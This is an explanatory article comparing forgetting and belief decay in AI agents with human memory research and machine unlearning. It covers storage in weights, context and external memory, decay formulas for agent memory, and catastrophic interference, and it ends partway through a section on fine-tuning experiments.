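# Forgetting and belief decay in learning agents, compared with machine unlearning

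## What it means for a learning agent to forget

A learning agent is a computer program that takes in information, keeps some of it, and uses what it has kept to answer questions or carry out tasks. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. Agents can lose information in ordinary operation because designers deliberately let old entries fade, new training disturbs what earlier training put in place, or nothing refreshes an old fact. Machine unlearning is a procedure meant to remove chosen training data, knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Researchers use "forgetting" for all these cases and for several different outcomes. For example, an agent that no longer names an author's birthplace may have lost the fact, or may still hold it but fail to produce it.

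### What counts as a belief

A belief, in the operational sense, is information an agent holds that makes it answer or act as if something were so. The definition makes no claim about inner experience. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give the idea a testable form. They treat a belief about a yes-or-no matter as a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which an observer infers from some of a model's outputs and then uses to predict the rest. In one of their settings the matter is whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, and the outputs include a stated probability, a decision whether to order a test, and a bet at given odds. For a choice between two actions their formula is

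logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), a is the action, and α and β are constants that the observer estimates for each kind of question. With β above zero, a higher z makes the action likelier. If one number predicts the whole spread of answers and decisions tolerably well, "belief" is a useful description of what the model does. If the answers go their separate ways, it is not.

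On this account, a single reply is weak evidence of what a model believes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) also ask whether a model uses a fact in distantly related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether the network represents the fact as it represents ordinary knowledge. For example, a model that believes their invented claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes oven-control software. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) adds that two models can give the same answer today but revise it at different speeds when new evidence arrives, so they hold the same belief only if they also agree after seeing that evidence.

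### Weights, context window and external memory

An agent might learn the invented fact that the novelist Dorrit Hale was born in the harbour town of Marrowick. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory systems, distinguishes three places where an agent can keep such a fact.

The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the network turns input text into output. A fact gets into them through training, in small steps. The model reads "Dorrit Hale was born in" and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose it gives Marrowick, treated as one token, a probability p of 1 per cent. The training program converts this into an error score, the loss L = −log p, which comes to about 4.6. At 50 per cent the loss would be about 0.7, and at certainty zero. The program then works out, for each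 weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. That list of slopes is the gradient, and gradient descent moves every weight a little way downhill:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, ∇L is the gradient, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. One step might raise Marrowick from 1 per cent to 2, and repeated steps raise it further.

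What a model can do with a fact it has learned depends partly on the training text. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) teaches a model invented facts either by repeating one sentence in two formats or by using 24 varied examples, which reword the fact, turn it into questions, spell out a consequence or contrast it with common knowledge. One of the invented facts is that a certain metal melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some of the test questions ask the model to recite this, and others ask it to reason from it, for instance about whether a vessel made of the metal could hold liquid nitrogen. A model can lose the ability to recite a fact before it loses the ability to reason from it, or the reverse.

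The weights contain no separate entry for "Hale". Each training step changes many weights, and each weight also affects answers about other things. Later training can therefore disturb the fact, and nobody can look it up and delete it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives this difficulty of inspection and deletion, along with the cost of updating, as the reason most deployed agents keep such facts outside the network.

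Developers usually stop training a model before release, and Liang and colleagues note that its weights stay fixed from then on. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026), however, is about agents that keep updating their weights from experience after deployment, and *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edits its own weights without gradient descent.

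Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. Hale's birthplace enters the window when a user pastes in an interview with her, a search tool returns one, or the agent writes the birthplace down while working. None of these changes the weights, so two models with identical weights can answer a question about her birthplace differently if only one has the interview in its window. The window holds up to a million tokens in Anthropic's current flagship Claude models, according to the company's *Parametric memory and context*, but the text is lost when the session ends unless something has copied it elsewhere.

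In a long session, an agent can lose information sooner, because compaction replaces the older part of the context with a short summary to save space. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) calls compaction "lossy by design" and warns that an overly aggressive summary can drop details that only later prove important. If the summary reads "discussed Hale's early life", Marrowick is no longer in the context window.

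External memory is anything outside the network that the agent can read back later, such as a folder of notes or a database. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a system in which the model requests file operations and the developer's software carries them out. The agent creates a note saying that Hale was born in Marrowick. In a later session, it lists the folder and opens the note, which returns the sentence to the context window. The agent can replace Marrowick with another town or delete the file, each with a single command.

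Retrieval can be more elaborate than opening a file. *Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026) describes a program that breaks each turn of a conversation into entities and relations, so Hale and Marrowick would become two linked nodes. It compares the entities in a question with the stored nodes, keeps those above a similarity score of 0.75, starts from the best five, and follows links for at most two steps until it has 15 nodes. A question about "the woman who wrote the lighthouse novels" could fall below the cutoff, in which case the entry would remain intact in the graph but contribute nothing to the answer.

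A note affects an answer only after its text enters the context window. Neither a note nor a pasted interview changes the weights unless someone trains on it, and deleting the note doesn't change them either. Anyone who says an agent has forgotten where Hale was born therefore needs to specify whether they mean its notes, its context window or its weights.

### Four meanings of "forgotten"

An agent can change its answer without forgetting anything. If it drops Marrowick as Hale's birthplace because a parish register shows that Hale was born inland, it has learned something. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting as the loss of information from a learner's earlier state, and distinguishes it from both falling accuracy and a justified change of mind. The paper's test is to train the learner on data drawn from its own predictions. These data contain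 nothing new, so the predictions should stay the same on average, and a systematic shift means that the update has lost information.

For example, a learner that has counted seven heads and three tails in ten coin tosses puts the chance of heads at 7/10. One more head would move the estimate to 8/11, and one more tail would move it to 7/11. Weighted by the learner's own probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, these average 7/10 again, so the counting rule does not forget in this sense. A rule that let the estimate slide toward one half with every toss would forget. Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian updating, of which counting is a simple case, never does.

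That settles when a change is a loss. It leaves open what "lost" amounts to, and here four conditions share the name.

*Output failure* means that the agent no longer produces the fact when asked, whether or not it still stores the fact.

*Loss of access* means that a store still holds the information but the usual question no longer brings it out. *Loss of storage* means that the information itself has gone, so that the agent can regain it only from outside. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, draw this line for facts in the weights, and they draw it from behaviour alone. They put each question q to a model several times and compute g(q), the share of gradable replies that are correct. Then, for a fact f,

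the model encodes f if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E_f

the model knows f if g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q_f

The set E_f contains prompts that recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in training, such as the opening of an encyclopaedia article up to the missing word. Q_f contains ordinary questions in different wordings and in both directions, from author to town and from town to author. A model that completes the sentence in Hale's encyclopaedia entry but cannot answer which novelist came from Marrowick encodes the fact but does not know it. Calderon and colleagues switch off step-by-step reasoning for the encoding test because a model might otherwise work out the answer from other facts. Success on this test is good evidence that the weights hold the fact, but failure may only mean that nobody tried the right prompt.

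*Removal of influence* means that the training data that taught the fact no longer affect the model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, would reserve the name "machine unlearning" for this condition. They judge it by the retrain standard, which compares the model with one trained without those data.

Output failure, loss of access and loss of storage can each occur without removing all of the training data's influence. Suppose a model learned that the novelist Hale was born in Marrowick from a single long interview, and Hale now wants the interview removed. A filter that blocks every reply containing "Marrowick" produces output failure but leaves the weights unchanged. Loss of access, by definition, leaves the fact stored in the model. Loss of storage removes the fact, but the model may have also learned other things from the interview, such as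 Hale's turns of phrase or the habit of setting imitations of her novels among fishing boats.

Yoon and colleagues call such abilities derived capabilities. Their example is a model trained without permission on another model's worked solutions to math problems. The model could lose all of those solutions and still keep the reasoning skill it learned from them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) attributes the difficulty to latent patterns in the training data that can later appear in outputs unlike any of the original examples.

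Removing the interview's influence also doesn't guarantee that the model will stop giving the answer. If an encyclopaedia entry on Hale remains in the training data, a model free of all influence from the interview should still answer "Marrowick". Yoon and colleagues consider this the correct result, though Hale might see it as a failure if she wanted privacy. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) addresses a related ambiguity. A request to remove certain examples may be a request to remove the whole kind of content they represent, and a method suited to one task may not suit the other.

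### Four models that fail the same question

Models can fail to state a fact for different reasons, even when their replies are identical. Suppose four models are asked "Where was Dorrit Hale born?" and none gives the correct answer, "Marrowick". The first refuses to answer. The second fails only when the question is worded this way. The third fails with every wording tried, but answers correctly after a brief reminder in training. The fourth never learned the fact. All four could reply "I don't know", because developers can train a model to refuse in those words.

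| Model | Output failure | Loss of access | Loss of storage | Training data without influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fails in this wording | Yes | Yes, for this wording | No | No |
| Answers after a reminder | Yes | Possibly | Possibly, in part | No, if it relearns unusually fast |
| Never learned the fact | Yes | Nothing to reach | Nothing to lose | Yes, there was none |

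If asked to plan a walking tour of Hale's childhood, the refusing model might still send visitors to Marrowick. In that case, it still holds the belief by the operational definition, because the information still affects its behavior. Its developers have achieved suppression, a change that stops a model from showing knowledge but leaves it in the weights.

Asking about a fact in several ways can reveal that a model still stores it but has trouble retrieving it. Calderon and colleagues give the example that a model may correctly say the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet be unable to say which band played its first gig there. A tester who asked only the second question would record the fact as missing, but might find it by asking ten differently worded questions.

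For the model that needs a reminder, the strength of the evidence depends on what the reminder contains. If the training text states that Hale was born in Marrowick, any working model would eventually learn this. The useful measure is relearning savings, or how much less training the model needs than for a comparable fact it never learned. As Zhou points out, a model that partly forgot a fact and one that never learned it can perform alike until training resumes. Familiarity with Hale's name might also give the model a head start, so the comparison model should have seen the same names without the link between them. A reminder that omits the answer provides clearer evidence. If a few lines about Hale's novels are enough for the model to recall Marrowick, then, barring a lucky guess, the town came from its weights.

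The model that never learned the fact has nothing to recover, so strictly speaking it has not forgotten anything. Machine unlearning tries to reproduce this model's state, although on this one question the model looks the same as the other three. The difference matters for safety because it determines whether an agent that has stopped following a rule needs a prompt or fresh training, and whether a model that has stopped describing how to make a weapon could still be made to do so.

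## Decay of beliefs with time and disuse

Decay is the weakening of a stored belief with time or disuse, when nothing new competes with it. Interference is the damage that new learning does to an old belief in the same store. An experimenter could tell the two apart by teaching a learner a fact, preventing any further learning, and testing the learner later. Any loss would be decay. This test is nearly impossible with people because they cannot stop having experiences, and psychologists have argued for about a century over which process causes ordinary forgetting. The test is easy with a computer program, and most stored facts are unchanged when it ends. When an agent's beliefs do fade with time, it is nearly always because someone wrote a rule that makes them fade, often modeled on human memory.

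### The forgetting curve in people

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured forgetting on himself in 1879 and 1880. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, timed how long he needed to relearn each list after a delay, and measured retention as the share of the original learning time that he saved. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) gives his figures as 58 per cent after 20 minutes, 44 per cent after an hour, 36 per cent after nine hours, 34 per cent after a day, 25 per cent after six days and 21 per cent after 31 days. Dros spent 70 hours repeating the experiment on himself. Dros's curve looked much the same, except that after 31 days he saved only 4 per cent.

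The curve falls steeply and then flattens, and it flattens too much to be exponential. In exponential decay, equal stretches of time remove equal fractions of what remains. Ebbinghaus lost about a fifth of his remaining savings between the first hour and the ninth. At that pace he would have had less than a millionth left after a month, instead of 21 per cent. The equation he published in 1885 was

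Q(t) = 1.84 / ((log₁₀ t)^1.25 + 1.84)

where Q is the share saved and t is the time in minutes. He offered it only as a shorthand for his own results. Murre and Dros fitted several curves to his data and to three replications, and a single exponential did far worse than the others on every set. Wixted (2004), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*, reports the same for a variety of other experiments, which a power law, R(t) = a·t^(−b), describes well. All the curves that fit share one property: the proportional rate of loss keeps falling. A memory that has lasted a month will probably lose a smaller fraction of its strength tomorrow than one formed an hour ago.

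### Whether time itself causes forgetting

A forgetting curve shows how much people forget but not why. In 1924 the psychologists Jenkins and Dallenbach tried to use sleep to test whether memories decay with time or are disrupted by new experiences, which is called interference. Their subjects learned nonsense syllables and then either slept or stayed awake until the recall test. A sleeping brain is still biologically active, so decay should continue, but it takes in little new information. Decay theory therefore predicted equal forgetting in both conditions, while interference theory predicted less forgetting after sleep. The subjects recalled more after sleep, and most psychologists abandoned decay theory.

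McGeoch added a conceptual objection in 1932. He argued that time does not cause forgetting any more than it causes the physical deterioration of ageing, and that some process that takes place in time must cause it. A defender of decay can accept this and name a process, such as metabolic wear on the memory trace in the brain. McGeoch doubted that explanation but could not rule it out.

Interference theory then ran into difficulties too. Underwood noticed in 1957 that people forgot 20 per cent of a list in a day in some studies and nearly 80 per cent in others. The number of lists they had learned beforehand explained almost all of the difference, so he blamed most forgetting on earlier learning. But he and Ekstrand later found that the effect disappeared when people spread the earlier learning over four days, which is closer to how they learn outside a laboratory.

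Wixted attributes forgetting to mental activity after learning. In his account, new memories need time to consolidate, or stabilize, and almost any mental effort before then can disturb them, even if it is unrelated to the original material. He cites an experiment from 1900 in which Müller and Pilzecker had people study a second list either 17 seconds or six minutes after the first. Only the 17-second gap harmed recall of the first list an hour and a half later. If memories grow more resistant to disruption as they age, forgetting should slow over time, which matches the observed forgetting curve.

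The sleep experiment now looks like weaker evidence against decay than it did in 1924. Murre and Dros point to recent studies, with better controls for fatigue and time of day, in which sleep helped memory more than the absence of interference alone would explain. Some of the sleepers' advantage may therefore come from a benefit of sleep itself, in which case the experiment does not rule out decay. Murre and Dros could not separate decay from interference in their own data either, because the longer Dros waited, the more lists he had learned in between. Interference has good experimental support, but nobody has either demonstrated pure decay in people or ruled it out.

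### Why a trained model does not fade

If nobody trains a model, its weights will be the same a year from now, barring hardware faults. A model that gave "Marrowick" a 90 per cent probability as Dorrit Hale's birthplace will still give it 90 per cent in reply to the same prompt. A belief can become outdated if the world changes, but the model will assign it the same probability as before.

Researchers do plot forgetting curves for model weights, but against further training rather than idle time. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) tracks how well language models retain one special batch of text as training continues on other text. Retention fell toward a baseline and levelled off there, and larger models forgot less. The curve describes interference, since retention would have stayed constant if training had stopped.

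The training technique called weight decay is different again. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, on top of the usual gradient step:

θ_new = (1 − ηλ) θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here λ sets the strength of the shrinkage. Developers use the technique to keep weights small, which discourages a network from fitting noise in its training data. During long training on other material, it could weaken a belief that the new material doesn't reinforce. But it acts on all the weights regardless of when the model last used a fact, and it stops when training stops.

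Text in a context window does not fade with time either, though an agent can lose it through compaction or when a session ends. That leaves external memory, where a designer can make each entry decay over time.

### The arithmetic of designed decay

The most common rule gives each entry a retention score

R = exp(−t/S)

where t is the time since the agent stored or last used the entry, and S is the entry's strength, in the same units of time. With S = 5 days, R is 0.37 after 5 days and 0.14 after 10. It falls to 0.05 when t = S · ln 20, which is about 15 days.

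Suppose the agent retrieves the entry on day 5, and the system then resets the elapsed time to zero and doubles S to 10 days. On day 10, R is 0.61 instead of 0.14, and it falls to 0.05 on day 35, 20 days later than it would have without the retrieval.

R is a score stored beside the entry, and it has no effect until another part of the program acts on it, for instance by deleting the entry. It is not the probability of a correct answer, and it does not measure how much of the entry is left. The sentence "Dorrit Hale was born in Marrowick" is as legible at R = 0.05 as at R = 1.

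Designers can also discount old evidence instead of whole entries. Suppose an agent estimates how likely a user is to order tea rather than coffee. At every order it multiplies the weight of all earlier orders by 0.9 and gives the new order a weight of 1. The weights, from newest to oldest, are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and their sum approaches

1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

The estimate is effectively based on about ten observations, however long the history. Since 0.9^k ≈ exp(−k/9.5), the decay follows the same exponential curve as before, with a strength of about 9.5 steps.

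Discounting helps when the world changes. If the user orders tea a hundred times and then coffee ten times, an agent that counts all orders equally puts the chance of coffee at 10/110, or 9 per cent. The discounting agent puts it at 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent.

In a stable world, the same discounting rule wastes information. If a user has a fixed 70 per cent chance of choosing tea, then after a thousand orders an estimate that weights every order equally is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points. The discounted estimate is still off by about 10 points, and more data will not improve it, because old evidence loses weight as fast as new evidence arrives. The right discount depends on how often the world changes, which the designer usually has to guess.

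A rule can also apply the discount at steps when no order arrives. After ten such steps, the total weight drops from 10 to about 3.5, but the estimate does not change. The agent's confidence decays, so the next order will move the estimate further than it otherwise would.

### Decay rules in agent memory

Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, applied the exponential rule to language-model memory. They built it into SiliconFriend, a companion chatbot, hoping that forgetting old and unimportant details would make it seem more natural. The strength S starts at 1 when an item first comes up in conversation. Each recall raises S by 1 and resets t to zero. They described the model as exploratory and highly simplified. They attributed the exponential formula to Ebbinghaus, as the makers of several later systems have done, but it is not his equation and fits his data poorly.

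Newer designs adjust the rate of decay to the entry. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, give each entry a strength

v(t) = v(0) · exp(−λ · (t − τ)^β)

where τ is the day the system created the entry and λ is smaller for more important entries. Importance combines relevance to the recent conversation, the age of the entry, and how often the agent has used it, with older uses discounted much as in the tea example. An entry whose importance reaches 0.7 moves to a long-term layer, where β is 0.8, and one that drops below 0.3 moves to a short-term layer, where β is 1.2. The gap between the thresholds prevents entries from flipping back and forth. With importance at zero, the half-lives are about 11 days in the long-term layer and 5 in the short-term one.

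The exponent β makes this a Weibull curve, a family that includes the simple exponential. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, recommend the same family, which they credit to Huang and colleagues (2025), in the form

w = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

Here Δτ is the time since the last successful retrieval, and η is the time at which the relevance w reaches 0.37, whatever the value of κ. The shape parameter κ determines how the loss is spread over time, with κ = 1 giving exponential decay. With η = 5 days and κ = 0.5, relevance falls to 0.64 after one day but is still 0.14 after 20, a long tail that resembles human forgetting. With κ = 2, it is 0.96 after one day and 0.02 after ten, which would suit information that holds for a while and then expires, such as a weekly menu.

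*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory for coding agents that uses R = exp(−t/S) but calculates S from an entry's number of uses, importance rating, number of confirmations, and emotional charge. R places the entry in one of five states: active above 0.8, warm down to 0.5, cold down to 0.2, archive down to 0.05, and forgotten at 0.05 or below. An entry from a source with no trust decays three times as fast as one from a fully trusted source.

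Rusu and colleagues score each node in their graph by a weighted sum of how recently and how often the agent used it, how many links it has and how old it is. The recency term has a half-life of 90 days. Every 400 turns of conversation, the system removes nodes that score below 0.10. With the published weights, recency alone keeps a node above that threshold for about 160 days after its last use.

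All these rules treat disuse as a sign that an entry matters less, which is often wrong. A user may not mention a nut allergy for months, but it will still matter the next time the agent orders food. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood, 2026) addresses this with a system called NMAFC, in which facts about who the user is never decay. Facts about the current context fall below the threshold of 0.1 after 46 turns without use, or after 206 turns if the agent had already retrieved them ten times. Passing states lose half their weight every turn. The system measures time in conversation turns instead of days, so a month of silence causes no decay.

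### What becomes of a faded entry

Two systems can use the same decay curve but differ in whether a decayed fact can be recovered. SSGM, in the table below, is Lam and colleagues' proposed framework.

| System | Fate of a faded entry | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| MemoryBank | Forgetting, with a probability that each recall lowers | A new statement of the fact, unless a summary preserves it |
| FadeMem | Deletion, when strength is too low or the entry has been dormant too long | A new statement of the fact, unless a merged entry preserves it |
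| SuperLocalMemory V3.3 | Coarser search data, then deletion at R = 0.05 | Ordinary search until deletion, a new statement afterwards |
| Rusu and colleagues' graph | Deletion of the node and all its links | A new statement of the fact |
| SSGM | Exclusion from search results, with pruning or archiving | Replay from a permanent log |
| NMAFC | Transfer to a searchable archive | Any query that matches it |

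Deletion is loss of storage for the deleted entry, but details from it can remain elsewhere in the store. MemoryBank may keep them in its daily summaries or its portrait of the user, and FadeMem may keep them in merged entries.

SuperLocalMemory's intermediate states are closer to loss of access. To find an entry, the system compares a query with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the entry's meaning. As R falls, the system is designed to store those numbers less precisely, from 32 bits each to 8, 4 and finally 2. The text stays intact, but a search is more likely to miss it. In one of Bhardwaj's tests, with half the entries compressed, searches returned on average 68 per cent of the top ten results that they returned at full precision. The current release keeps all embeddings at full precision by default, so for now most users' entries would not lose precision before deletion.

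Lam and colleagues propose a conceptual framework that keeps a permanent log of raw events alongside the working memory, so that the system can restore what it pruned or distorted. They report no experiments with the framework. A permanent log would also preserve a false entry that an attacker had planted, and the system could later restore it.

NMAFC can still retrieve a fact after it fades, because the archive contains every fact the system has ever written and each query searches both the archive and the working memory. The system produces up to five ranked lists, two from the working memory and three from the archive, and adds up each fact's scores across them. A fact that has left the working memory can appear only in the three archive lists, so in practice fading lowers its rank.

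### Tests of designed decay

None of the published tests cleanly shows that decay improves an agent's answers. Zhong and colleagues tested SiliconFriend on 194 questions about ten days of simulated conversation with 15 virtual users. The chatbot retrieved the right memory for 71 to 86 per cent of the questions, depending on the language and the underlying model. They say MemoryBank can work with or without forgetting but report no comparison of the two, so the results don't show what forgetting contributed.

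Bhardwaj simulated 170 facts over 30 days. The program used 20 of them daily, 50 every third day and 100 only once. At the end, 12 hours after the last use, average retention was 0.345 for the daily facts and 0.165 for those used every third day, and the facts used once were gone. The rule separates used facts from unused ones, but even the used facts decay quickly. The fitted S for the daily facts was 11.28 hours, so R would fall to the deletion line of 0.05 after about 34 hours. A fact that a programmer had used every day for a month could be deleted over a weekend. Facts used every third day would cross the line after about 20 hours, long before their next use.

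Bhardwaj also ran the system on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about very long synthetic conversations. It answered 70.4 per cent of 304 questions correctly, compared with 74.8 per cent reported for the previous version, which had no forgetting. He attributes the drop to a more complicated search that uses seven methods instead of four. Because the search and the forgetting changed at the same time, it is unclear how much of the drop, if any, came from forgetting.

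Wei and colleagues simulated 30 days of interaction and checked how many critical facts, such as a user's preferences and constraints, each memory system retained. FadeMem retained 82.1 per cent, losing nearly one fact in five, while using 55 per cent of the storage. Mem0, a rival that used all of the storage, retained 78.4 per cent. On LoCoMo questions that require combining several facts, FadeMem scored 29.43 on F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100, against 28.37 for Mem0. Removing the merging of related entries lowered FadeMem's score to 13.63, and removing the two layers lowered it to 19.45. Wei and colleagues did not report a version with only decay removed, and the large effect of merging suggests that it accounts for much of the benefit.

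Rusu and colleagues come closest to testing deletion by itself. They built a graph of 27,021 nodes from the conversations behind 500 questions and compared it with a copy after one round of pruning, which removed 9.8 per cent of the nodes. F1 (on a scale of 0 to 1) was 0.292 before pruning and 0.293 after. The share of answers that a language model judged correct fell from 30.0 to 28.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval for the change from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 0.6. Light pruning therefore did little harm, but most answers were already wrong before pruning, and one round is a mild test of a rule meant to run for years.

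Edogun and colleagues ran the most careful comparison, between NMAFC and plain retrieval, which keeps the transcript and searches it in chunks. Both systems answered the same 1,985 LoCoMo questions one after the other, using the same language model, and a second model judged the answers without being told which system had produced them. The two systems were both right or both wrong on 1,473 questions, so any difference in their scores comes from the other 512. On the four types of question that comparable studies report, NMAFC scored 71.4 per cent, with about a third less text in the prompt, and plain retrieval scored 64.6. Plain retrieval did better on a fifth type, whose reference answers are often long paraphrases of what someone said. With that type included, NMAFC scored 63.4 per cent and plain retrieval 61.4, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.085).

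Most of NMAFC's lead came from questions about dates, on which it scored 71.7 per cent against 46.1. When it stores a fact, it converts phrases such as "two weekends ago" into calendar dates, while plain retrieval often finds the phrase without the date it refers to. This advantage is unrelated to decay. When Edogun and colleagues let the decay weight affect the ranking of search results, a measure of how often the search could reach the answer fell by 5.3 points, so they left the feature off. They conclude that the decay curve is useful for deciding what stays in working memory, not for ranking results. Because NMAFC searches its archive on every query, the experiment could not measure what an agent loses when faded facts become unreachable.

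## Interference from new learning

Weights do not fade on their own, so when a model loses a fact from its weights, the cause is almost always later training. Training that corrects one answer can spoil another that depends on the same weights. Interference also affects people, but it was far more severe in early neural networks.

### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 sums that add one to a single digit, such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 4. Once the network got them all right, they trained it on the 17 sums that add two. Within five rounds, its score on the first set fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent. After ten rounds it was 1 per cent, and after 15 the network got none of them right.

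People forget much more slowly in comparable conditions. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had people learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learn a different adjective for each syllable. The participants forgot the first pairs gradually. McCloskey and Cohen simulated this procedure too, and their network again lost the first set abruptly. Roger Ratcliff reported similar losses in several other networks in 1990, and the effect became known as catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting.

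Researchers had known that new training would disturb old knowledge, but most had expected the disturbance to be mild. Some losses were less complete than they looked. Hetherington and Seidenberg showed in 1989 that a network that failed every old item could often relearn them quickly, though later experiments found losses without this rapid relearning. Most early remedies tried to make the network's internal representations of old and new items overlap less. This reduced forgetting but often made the network generalize less well to new inputs.

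### Two inputs that share two weights

A network with two weights and one output is enough to show why overlap matters. It multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds the results:

answer = w₁k₁ + w₂k₂

Suppose the weights are (1, 0), and the network correctly answers 1 to an old input, k_old = (1, 0). It now has to learn to answer −1 to a new input, k_new = (0.6, 0.8). At present it answers 0.6, which is 1.6 too high. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the number it multiplies, so training moves the weights along the direction of k_new until the error is gone:

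(1, 0) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.04, −1.28)

The network now outputs −1 for the new input, as required. Its output for the old input has dropped from 1 to 0.04, although the new training never included that input.

The model had enough capacity for both answers, since the weights (1, −2) would give 1 for the old input and −1 for the new one. Training on the new input alone cannot reach these weights, because every step along k_new also changes the first weight, which the old answer depends on. Alternating between the two inputs would reach them.

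The size of the damage follows from the overlap of the two inputs, which is their dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Since both inputs have length 1,

change in old answer = change in new answer × overlap = −1.6 × 0.6 = −0.96

A new input of (0, 1) would have no overlap with the old input, so the old answer would not change. A new input of (0.96, 0.28), which is nearly the same as the old one, would lower the old answer to −0.88.

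In a large network, gradients take the place of the inputs. A small training step on a new example changes the loss on an old one by approximately

change in L_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

If the two gradients have no weights in common, their dot product is zero and the old loss does not change. If they point in similar directions, learning the new example improves the old answer. If they point in opposing directions, it makes the old answer worse, and the harm grows the more both examples rely on the same weights. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) develops this idea with the neural tangent kernel, a table of the dot products between a network's gradients on different examples. By this rule, a model that learns the birthplaces of a hundred new novelists is more likely to forget Dorrit Hale's than one that learns a hundred boiling points.

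### Overlap and capacity in language models

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested the rule by varying the overlap. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on invented places and the countries they belong to. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a narrower set of data. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee, and two other kinds fell in between. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how closely the model's internal representations of each kind of name resembled those of real cities. They then taught it 10,000 facts of each kind and recorded how far its accuracy fell on known facts outside the training data.

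| Name of the invented place | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, the city-like names caused a 39-point drop, while the random codes never caused a drop of more than 4 points. Both kinds should have done similar damage if the model had simply run out of capacity. Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with the same multiplication as in the two-weight example. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan toward Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two names.

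Capacity does matter when a model is nearly full. Two weights cannot fit three unrelated answers. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) took small models trained on different amounts of English and Spanish text and fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but one trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Developers often train small models for a very long time to keep running costs low, so some widely used models may be close to this limit.

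The gradient rule describes one small step and may not hold over a whole fine-tuning run. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, measured how small changes to the weights affected each fact's margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and its strongest rival. These measurements predicted the effects of other small changes with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 in models of up to 14 billion parameters. But all five of their preregistered predictions about forgetting failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had checked the method on. Overlap at the start of training therefore indicates which facts are at risk, but does not reliably predict which ones the model will forget.

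### Old facts that disappear and return

Even with overlap, a fact that disappears from a model's answers may still be in its weights. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which such facts often remain. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, an employer and a field of study. For each attribute, the researchers randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for the 2,000 people in set A and the other for the 2,000 in set B. If Boston was in A's half, for example, nobody in B could come from Boston.

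Once the model could recall every fact in both sets, Palit and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 new people without showing it the old biographies again. In one version, C, the new people's answers came from both halves. In the other, B′, they came only from the second half, as in B.

Fine-tuning on C produced ordinary forgetting, with recall of both A and B declining slowly and steadily. Fine-tuning on B′ barely affected B at first, but recall of A collapsed to 12 per cent within about 50 steps, when the model had learned less than half of the new facts. Recall of A partly recovered as the model learned the rest, then slowly declined, reaching 29 per cent after 1,200 steps. A second transformer, with the additional layers that most language models have, followed a milder version of the same course. Its recall of A fell to 53 per cent, recovered to 93 and then declined to 75.

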